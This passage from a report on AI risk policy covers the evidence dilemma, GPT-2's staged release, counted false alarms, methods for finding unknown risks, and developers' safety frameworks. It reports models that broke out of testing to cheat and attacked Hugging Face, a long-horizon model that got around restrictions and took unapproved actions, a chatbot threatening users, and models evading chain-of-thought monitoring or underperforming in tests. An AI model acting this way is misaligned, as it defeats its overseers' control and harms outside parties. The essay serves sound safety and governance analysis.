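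The *International AI Safety Report* has changed how it describes this evidence dilemma. The 2025 edition said that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while the 2026 edition warns that acting early can entrench ineffective measures. The newer wording slightly strengthens the case for waiting, since a government can drop an unnecessary rule more easily than an entrenched one.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others give no sign until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions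 before it broke apart on the tenth. If every launch had the same independent chance r of failing, the chance of nine successes in a row would be

(1 − r)⁹

If each flight independently has a probability r of failing, the chance of nine successes in a row falls to 5% only when r reaches about 28%. Nine good flights were therefore compatible with a very dangerous vehicle, and a short record of harmless AI releases is similarly weak evidence of safety.

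Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The comparison fits some AI harms but does not fit unspecified risks very well. Researchers had identified the disease and the people who got it, and had measured how much more often smokers died of it, but nobody has similar evidence for a harm that has not been described.

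Casper and colleagues' better argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, none of which requires a government to know which harm to expect.

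The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* reports Bommasani's view that governments should use policy to produce evidence faster and should not let a lack of evidence stop them from acting. By 2025 he and a larger group were recommending tests before release, more public disclosure and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, all of which resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list. Transformer had already noted that the 2024 group's "blueprint", which would match possible conditions to policy responses, looked very much like a set of if-then commitments.

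People might disagree about what counts as evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group he then commissioned, counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, along with harms already observed. On this view, a measured decline in how well people can monitor a model is evidence, even if the model has hurt nobody.

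Pachocki's limit would be a substantive rule because it would restrict which models developers may train. Lack of evidence is therefore a stronger objection to it than to, say, requiring companies to report their models' log-perplexity.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people pay too much attention to capability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people built products, learned to use them and reorganised their work. They argue that harm depends less on what a model can do than on where people deploy it and how good the defences are. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and web browsers can better stop the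 theft, whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend improving resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This is the best answer that supporters of waiting have to unspecified risk, because a hospital with good backups can recover even from an attack that nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, calls estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI "not meaningful" because there are no past data for calibrating predictions.

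The wet-lab trial supports their view, since AI did not visibly help novices finish the core tasks. The incidents of 2026 are harder for them to explain, because the models that attacked Hugging Face did their damage in testing, before any customer had used them. If AI harms people mainly through deployment, the slow spread of new products should give everyone time to prepare, but it gives no such time when the harm happens before release.

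OpenAI's poor security was partly to blame for the attack, as a defender of the essay could argue, and that is a reason to invest in resilience. But the public's defences cannot replace the laboratory's own, which failed first in this case.

The incidents also affect every argument for waiting, because waiting usually means running more tests. In the calculation above, t was a small, certain loss. After July 2026, it also has to include the chance that the test causes an incident. A developer who wants to wait for evidence about a strong model's abilities first needs a safe place to collect it, which may require precautions against abilities that nobody has measured yet.

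On the other hand, the attack showed how people learn by waiting. A model breaking out of a test in order to cheat was once a speculative worry. It is now a specific risk with a known route, and developers can design safeguards against it, but an outside company was harmed first. Learning this way is reasonable only if the first harm is likely to be small enough to recover from.

### GPT-2 and the dispute over caution

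The best-known example of early caution is OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. When OpenAI announced the model in February, it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers called the fears overblown or disingenuous, and that one AI publication printed an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

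OpenAI said when it released the full GPT-2 model in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but its earlier restrictions may have prevented misuse. The period after the release is more informative. Anyone could then download the model, and no wave of harm comparable to the original fears seems to have followed. The fears had some basis, since outside researchers had found that readers judged GPT-2's text fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The alarm was probably false for GPT-2 itself, but it looks more justified as a warning about text generators in general, because scammers and propagandists now use much stronger ones.

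In a March 2025 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI attributed this caution to mistaken assumptions. It said that many people at the company had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, and had therefore treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting history. According to Nolan, he said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, an approach the company now recommends as iterative deployment.

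Brundage mainly worried about the burden of proof. He thought the post implied that people who raise concerns are alarmists and that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". OpenAI can fairly point out that the misuse it feared from GPT-2 mostly did not appear. That does not make delaying the full release a mistake, because the delay was short and researchers could study smaller versions in the meantime.

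Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. Experience with one model is a good guide to the next only if the two are similar, and Astra's control over its chain of thought was several times greater than its predecessor's.

### Counting false alarms

GPT-2 is one case, and people on either side can find others. Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody claimed that governments had regulated a risk unnecessarily. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science showed with at least "high confidence" (67–95%)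 that the risk was not real. Of 88 alleged false alarms, 4 met these criteria. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) presented an earlier version of the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
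| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. Their figures show that critics of regulation often pick bad examples, since nearly a third of the supposed false alarms concerned real dangers. But the figures do not show how often precautions are unnecessary, because the cases are complaints, many from a handful of books, not a random sample of regulations or warnings.

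The share of false alarms also depends heavily on which cases are counted and how the undecided ones turn out. Counting only the 28 real risks and the 4 false alarms raises it from 4.5% to 12.5%. If all the unsettled risks and all the alarms that regulators ignored turned out to be baseless, it would be 53%. That figure is certainly too high, because the ignored alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

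In a hostile review on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance objected that "high confidence" was Hansen and Tickner's own judgement, and that their definition counted an alarm as false only if a regulator had acted on it. The second objection matters for AI because most precautions there have been voluntary. Under this definition, the alarm over GPT-2 could not have counted as false, since no government ordered the model's staged release.

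One of the four genuine false alarms shows both the benefits and the risks of waiting. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza made twelve American soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which was in effect an if-then commitment. According to some experts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it because people might die while the vaccine was being delivered. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began.

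The government decided to vaccinate everyone. Two studies, one of volunteers and one of monkeys, suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme continued, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, appeared in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people, and some of those affected died.

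Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to use the vaccine rather than store it was not obviously wrong. Whether storing it would have been better depended on whether officials could distribute it faster than the virus spread. An AI developer that wants to wait has the same problem. It can wait for a tripwire if it has a finished safeguard that it can switch on in a day, but if it would first have to invent a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, it has to start long before the tripwire is reached.

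### The charge of hype

An accusation of hype alone is not much help in judging an AI company's warning or its partial retraction, because people can make the accusation against both. Critics often say that AI companies exaggerate dangers because a frightening model sounds powerful, or because strict rules would burden smaller rivals. Some people called GPT-2's restricted release a publicity stunt for the first reason. When OpenAI played down that caution in a 2025 post, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the industry, described the post as "a way to hype AGI" too.

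A better approach is to look for evidence that would be more likely if the warning were sincere than if it were publicity. In terms of odds,

odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | sincere) / P(evidence | hype)

A sincere company and one seeking publicity are about equally likely to make a dramatic public statement, so the statement should hardly change anyone's mind. A delay that loses a great deal of revenue is stronger evidence. If a sincere company is four times as likely to accept such a delay as one seeking publicity, even odds that the company is sincere become four to one. One would still have to check that the product was otherwise ready, because a company that is behind schedule can present its lateness as caution.

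Private warnings are better evidence than public ones. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because opponents can use the documents in court. An employee who emails executives about a danger therefore creates a legal risk for the company and gets no publicity. The 2026 emails about monitoring fit this description, at least until reporters obtained them. It is also a good sign if a company lets outsiders test its claims and publish unfavourable results, or asks for rules that would burden it at least as much as its competitors.

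Pachocki's proposal is difficult to judge in this way. A common limit would restrain OpenAI, but it might also stop rivals from overtaking it. Restraint by OpenAI when its competitors did not hold back would be better evidence. OpenAI did show such restraint in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although by then it was also under great public pressure.

People who call for more evidence can have interests too. Casper and colleagues allege that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 proposal for evidence-based policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The group later added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton calls the AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore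 them. Knowing that someone is sincere does not establish that their warning is correct. The officials who ordered the swine flu vaccinations seem to have been sincere, and a danger that a company exaggerated for profit could still turn out to be real.

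## How do researchers turn a vague worry into a specific risk?

Waiting until a risk is specified only works if someone is trying to specify it. A safety team that sees a general improvement in a model's reasoning can start by writing out how the improvement could lead to harm. The team can then let people and other models explore the new model freely, compare it with its predecessor, and finally let a few staff use it under close monitoring. These methods find different problems, and none of them can prove that a model is harmless.

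### Threat modelling

A team can begin with a harm and work back to the abilities it would require. Engineers often draw the result as a fault tree. Suppose a criminal group wants to send itself a large payment from a bank. It has to get into the payment system, either with a stolen staff password or through an unknown software flaw, and the payment then has to get past the bank's fraud checks. If these steps succeed or fail independently,

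chance of theft = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] × q

where p₁ is the chance of getting in with a password, p₂ the chance of getting in through a flaw, and q the chance of passing the fraud checks. With values of 10%, 5% and 20%, the chance of theft is 2.9%. A model that doubles the group's chance of finding a usable flaw raises this to 3.8%. The theft becomes about a third more likely, not twice as likely, because the group already had another way in. The tree gives the team something to test, which is the model's skill at finding flaws in payment software. It also shows that better fraud checks would help whichever way the group got in.

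A jump in mathematical ability has no obvious victim, so a team would probably have to work forwards from the ability to possible harms. It might ask who depends on a mathematical problem being hard. Everyone who uses encryption does. If the model found a much faster way to solve the problem behind a common cipher, the harm would depend on whether anyone outside the company learned the method, whether banks and governments had already switched to another cipher, and whether somebody had stored old encrypted messages that they could now read. These possibilities form the branches of an event tree, many of which end harmlessly. The team could use the harmful branches to design a test, such as asking the model to attack deliberately weakened ciphers.

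Developers identify specific risks by starting from either possible harms or a model's capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a group that rates how developers manage risk. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the routes that could produce them. Its framework includes the scenario of a break-in to a fully patched network. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, starts from what its models can do.

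A team that works backwards from a list of harms will miss any harm not on the list. Working forwards requires noticing the ability first, and a general ability such as planning could lead to more harms than anyone can trace. Threat modelling can also narrow a search too early. Cohere's framework leaves out the risk that a model acts or copies itself without human control, partly because studies of that risk often lack "clear theoretical threat models". That is a fair reason to delay setting a capability threshold, but it doesn't justify ending the search, since nobody will write the missing threat models if every developer waits for someone else.

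Developers also publish little that outsiders can check. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal routes, and that no company publishes probabilities or severities for its threat models. Readers therefore can't challenge a developer's estimates as they can the 20% in the bank example.

### Open-ended red teaming

Red teams usually look for dangers that someone has already listed, but in open-ended red teaming, experts explore a model without a list and try to find new risks or new routes to known ones. They need time, access to the model and enough knowledge to recognise an unusual result. The novices in the wet-lab trial could not tell when a model suggested the wrong reagent, and a red team without a biologist might just as easily miss a suggestion that was good enough to be dangerous.

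This process mostly produces leads. A chemist might report that a model filled a gap in a published method, and colleagues would then have to find out whether the model can do so reliably and whether that would help anyone cause harm. Some leads change an existing threat model instead of adding a new one. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in much longer texts and may therefore learn to do tasks nobody trained it to do. If a red team found signs that a model was adopting useful intermediate goals by itself, the developer would probably have to revise several threat models at once.

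They recommend that developers use both their own staff and outsiders. Staff know the model better and can start earlier, but they may share the assumptions of the people who built it. Outsiders often get very little time. Apollo, for example, had three days to test Astra. Testers also try only what occurs to them and rarely watch a model work on one problem for a week, and the model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. The method therefore works well for surprises that appear within a few hours of skilled questioning but often misses those that are rare or slow to develop.

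### Automated capability discovery

A model can propose and try far more tasks than a team of people. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a system in which one model, called the scientist, looks for things that another model, the subject, can or cannot do. The same model can play both parts. The system works in a loop:

1. It keeps an archive of tasks, which at first contains only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
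2. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive, proposes a new family of tasks, and writes code to set and score them.
3. The scientist looks for errors in its proposal, checks how easily the subject copes, and adjusts the difficulty.
4. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts the tasks several times. A program marks those with a single right answer, and a model acting as judge marks the rest.
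6. The system records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently. The tasks join the archive, where they can influence later proposals.

OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both scientist and subject, and 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, code, legal texts and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a new version of a well-known logic riddle with 17 clues, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. The system is meant to find this kind of unevenness, since a person who knew only the first result would have guessed wrong about the second.

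Lu and colleagues then asked people to check the results. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic marking with human marking, Lu and colleagues used the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of answers marked correct by the system that people also marked correct, and R is the share of answers marked correct by people that the system also marked correct. A perfect match scores 1, and the system scored 0.86. Its mistakes were more often too generous than too strict.

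One of the successes shown looks doubtful for this reason. The task was to identify a solid object from drawings of its front, side and top. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high, then said the whole object was 5 units high without explaining what made up the other 2. A careful examiner would probably have asked for another attempt.

Agreement between the system and people was lowest on the tasks people rated very difficult. This is a serious weakness for a team worried about a stronger model, because the model's new abilities are most likely to show up on tasks people find hard to mark. The experiments covered only written tasks with a single exchange, so they could not have shown what a model does over several days with a computer. The scientist also still has to think of the task, although the subject's results influence the difficulty. Lu and colleagues recommend using the system alongside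 other safety tests.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

When programmers update a large program, they review the lines that changed instead of rereading everything. Researchers have borrowed this idea for AI models and call it model diffing. It compares two models, ideally a new one and an older one that people already understand, and produces a list of differences.

The simplest version compares what the models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Another model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences together. A model then summed up each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". To find out whether a hypothesis held up on 500 new prompts, they calculated

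frequency = prompts on which the difference appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which it points to the right model / prompts on which it appears

Accuracy and frequency can differ widely. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to give risky financial advice, then compared it with the original. The comparison produced the hypothesis that the altered model gave harmful advice, which had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. A team that sorted its findings by frequency alone might never have read that one. The altered model's answers were also shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the original.

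Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented differences. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method can therefore find a change without researchers specifying what to look for, but most changes are as mundane as this one.

Another experiment used a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither the comparison nor a second method, which used a separate model to analyse the text in more detail, detected this assumption. Both instead picked up side effects of the training, such as shorter and less complete answers. When Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure, they found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers could not reveal it.

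Researchers with access to a model's weights can look inside the network as well. They break its internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. A tool called a crosscoder learns a common dictionary of features for two models. For each feature i, one can calculate how far it belongs to model A:

share of A = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Here ‖dᵢᴬ‖ measures how strongly the feature contributes to reconstructing the activity of model A, and ‖dᵢᴮ‖ does the same for model B. A value near 1 means only A has the feature, and a value near 0.5 means both do. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features because they help it reconstruct both models. When researchers used one to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

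Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to correct this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation where they knew the right answers, the new version found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually raised more false alarms. They argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a danger is worse than checking a false alarm.

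In real models, researchers found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely it followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they suppressed the feature, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. They also found a feature in Llama for claims of American superiority. According to Anthropic's summary of this work, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the Qwen feature appeared in all five runs and the Llama feature in four of five.

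The researchers chose to compare these models after others had reported that a Chinese model refused politically sensitive questions, so Anthropic is a little generous in presenting the Chinese feature as an example of an unknown that ordinary tests can miss. Rediscovering a suspected difference shows that the tool works, but not how often it would find a difference that nobody suspected. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the tool to the most advanced models, though it had used a form of model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how signs of evaluation awareness developed during training.

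A single comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a small fraction may matter. An auditor who spent five minutes on each of 3,000 candidates would need 250 hours. The method also misses anything the two models share, so how much reassurance it provides depends on how well people understand the older model.

Comparing models has another drawback for a team worried about better reasoning, because ordinary prompts reveal habits, such as frequent use of tables, much more readily than abilities. Two models may answer a question about a recipe equally well even if only one of them could break into a bank's computer systems. The team would have to choose harder prompts, which would mean deciding in advance what kind of difference to look for.

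### Monitored internal use

Some failures appear only when people give a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a case. The company had given a limited number of staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During long tasks, it sometimes got around restrictions or took actions its users had not approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught these failures.

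OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new evaluations. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. Its earlier controls had mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed what is happening. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

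To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

Within a few weeks, a general concern about models that work for a long time had become a set of described failures with tests and safeguards. That is progress, but the evidence for the safeguards comes only from OpenAI and mostly concerns failures it already knew about. A replay cannot show whether the monitor would catch a new kind of failure. The attack on Hugging Face happened that month, so better safeguards in one part of the company were not enough to protect the rest of it.

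Internal use reveals problems that arise in the ordinary work of a developer's staff. It is much less likely to reveal what a criminal would do with the model, because few employees try to commit crimes with it. Like any test of a strong model, internal use can also cause an incident, so it makes sense only if access is limited, someone monitors the model, and staff can stop it before a mistake becomes serious. OpenAI similarly argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do.

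### How developers' frameworks score

Few developers have publicly committed to searching for unknown risks. In an assessment first published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues scored each developer's framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To score well on the group of criteria covering unknown risks, a developer must commit to a search before release, specify the time, resources and access the searchers will have, and explain why they have the right expertise. A search by the developer's own staff counts for 70% of this score and a search by outsiders for 30%.

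Amazon scored highest, at 10%, which on this scale means a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Its framework mentions that red teamers can provide early insights into new critical capabilities. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, and the chip maker NVIDIA scored 7%, and the other nine companies scored 0%. The table shows some of these scores beside two related ones from the revised assessment.

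| Developer | Searching for unknown risks before release | Threat modelling | Looking for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| G42 | 7% | 15% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 14% | 5% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 29% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 13% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 41% | 63% |

Meta does much better on the last measure because it says it will add new kinds of risk to its threat models as the outside world changes. This is useful, but it means Meta would learn about a danger after people already have the model.

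The zero scores rate only the written frameworks, and companies may do more than they have promised. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming as early as 2022 and has since supported the work on comparing models, while OpenAI clearly learned something from monitored use. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, but G42's score of 7% gives little sign of favouritism. The frameworks date from October 2025 or earlier, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced its own.

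A written commitment still matters, because a team with a release date can easily skip a search that nobody has promised. The first version of OpenAI's framework promised a continuous process for identifying unknown kinds of catastrophic risk, but the company removed that promise in an update.

### When a search finds nothing

Sooner or later a team has to stop searching, often without having found anything. How reassuring that is depends on the search's power, meaning the probability d that it would have found a danger if there was one. Suppose that before the search the team gave a probability p to the model having some dangerous ability. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

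probability after an empty search = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a search that would detect it 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. If the search would detect it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 15%, and the team has learned very little. Readers can therefore conclude almost nothing from a report that no dangerous capabilities were found unless they have some idea of how likely the search was to detect them.

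The number of attempts matters most when a behaviour is rare. As with *Challenger*'s nine good flights, a clean record doesn't rule out a problem. When a behaviour appears in one conversation in a thousand, testers who run 1,000 independent conversations have about a 37% chance of never seeing it. If customers later hold 10 million conversations a day, it will appear about 10,000 times a day. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the test conversations resemble real ones and the testers would recognise the behaviour.

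A team should try a different searcher before concluding that there is nothing left to find, because a search can stop producing new discoveries when the searcher runs out of ideas. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, about 20% of the proposals from the model acting as scientist were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was clearly unfinished. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over as scientist and looked for GPT-4o's abilities, it produced 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had found in itself, and many were more unusual.

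Researchers can estimate how often a search detects a behaviour by planting it in models and seeing whether the search finds it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports such a test on ten models that researchers had altered through extra training. One way of comparing internal features found the relevant change in all ten models, while an older method found it in six, and two others found it in five and four. If a team had used only the weakest method and found nothing, that would have been little evidence that the change was absent. Even ten out of ten is less conclusive than it looks, because a method with a true success rate of 74% would achieve it about one time in twenty.

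Using several methods helps only if they fail in different cases. Two methods that each find 60% of dangers would together miss 16% if their failures were independent. But both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested missed the assumption about the user's gender for the same reason, so using the second didn't help there. Reading a model's answers and then examining its internal features would be a better combination, because a model may represent an assumption internally without expressing it.

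Planted behaviours can only test whether a search finds dangers that somebody has already thought of. They may also be easier to find than a change that develops gradually over a whole training run. A team can say that its search would probably have found another model that gives bad financial advice. It has no comparable estimate for a kind of danger that nobody has planted, so an empty search should reduce its worry about those dangers much less.

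## How do company rules and laws treat a danger nobody has described?

Most safety rules in force in December 2026 require a developer to act only on harms that somebody has already named. A worry without a threat model usually leads to more research and seldom to a delay. But some developers add safeguards when they cannot show that a model is below a danger level. California also protects certain employees who report that their company has broken its own published rules, even if they cannot say what harm would follow.

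### OpenAI's five criteria

The promise to search for unknown kinds of risk, which OpenAI later removed, stood in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April 2025, the company tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: people can identify a causal route from the capability to a severe harm.
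2. Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: people could not cause the harm in that way, at that scale or for that cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing feasible to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

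OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It writes a threat model for each and sets two thresholds. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could create a danger with no ready precedent, so it needs safeguards during development.

A general gain in reasoning does not meet these criteria by itself. Researchers can measure the gain, but until someone describes how better reasoning could lead to severe harm, they cannot tell whether their measurement corresponds to any danger. The criteria have a practical purpose, since no safety team can build tests and safeguards for everything people can imagine. But they also make OpenAI likely to start tracking a danger late if its route to harm is hard to see.

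OpenAI puts some other worrying abilities into research categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. These are a model's abilities to work for a long time without human direction, deliberately underperform in tests, survive and copy itself, undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Some of these cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards OpenAI relies on. A drop in people's ability to monitor a model fits this description.

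However, several of the planned responses depend on a named harm. If a model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI may require proof that they would still hold, but only if the model is also rated High or Critical in a tracked area. If a model were very good at hiding its intentions but had no tracked ability, that would lead to more research.

AI self-improvement is a partial exception. OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI reasons that new capabilities and risks could then appear faster than people can identify them. So it already tracks one capability largely because of dangers it cannot list. It could do this because it could describe how faster research might cause oversight to fail, without specifying the harm that would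 follow.

Safety teams could argue for other general abilities in the same way. They would have to show which protection fails as a model gets better at reasoning, and how to measure the failure.

A general gain in capability can also trigger the framework's tests. OpenAI promises to test incremental updates that prove unexpectedly capable, as well as systems used only by its staff if they substantially advance the state of the art. These tests cover the tracked areas, so an unexpected jump in mathematics could lead OpenAI to check whether the model can help make a weapon, even if nothing about the jump suggested that it could.

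*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong commentary on the 2025 version of the framework, objects to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion and argues that a company must evaluate risks long before they become problems. OpenAI had already said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed a response from society as a whole. The commentary argues that such a response could not deal with the extreme persuasive ability that OpenAI had once listed as Critical.

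It also matters who looks for such dangers. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Reasoning on the list

Google DeepMind has come closer to listing reasoning itself as a danger. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safeguards before a model reaches such a level. It sets alert thresholds below that level, so that a model should trigger one before it becomes dangerous.

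How far below depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer needs to prepare. If an ability doubles every d months, the developer tests every m months, and safeguards take k months to build, then

alert threshold = danger level / 2^((m + k)/d)

Suppose the danger level is the ability to complete a 20-hour cyberattack. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, and a company tests every three months and needs four months to build safeguards, the alert should be set at about 7 hours. A model that jumps above the trend, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did, leaves less time. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas.

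The 2025 framework also had two levels for instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out and pursue intermediate goals. A model reaches Level 1 if it can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind could no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reaches Level 2 if Google DeepMind could not rule this out even with automated monitoring.

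A safety team can use these levels without knowing what a model would do after escaping control, whether that is a cyberattack, a theft or something nobody has thought of. But the levels cover only reasoning that helps a model evade people, so proving hundreds of theorems would not by itself bring a model to Level 1. Google DeepMind called this part of its approach exploratory. It regarded automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a reasonable safeguard at Level 1, but that is less reassuring since OpenAI's tests of Astra.

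OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements and published in May 2026, has a similar set of three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

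### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

Even when everyone agrees on a danger level, a developer has to decide how much evidence it needs before treating a model as having reached it. It could wait for proof that the model is dangerous, or it could add safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model is not dangerous.

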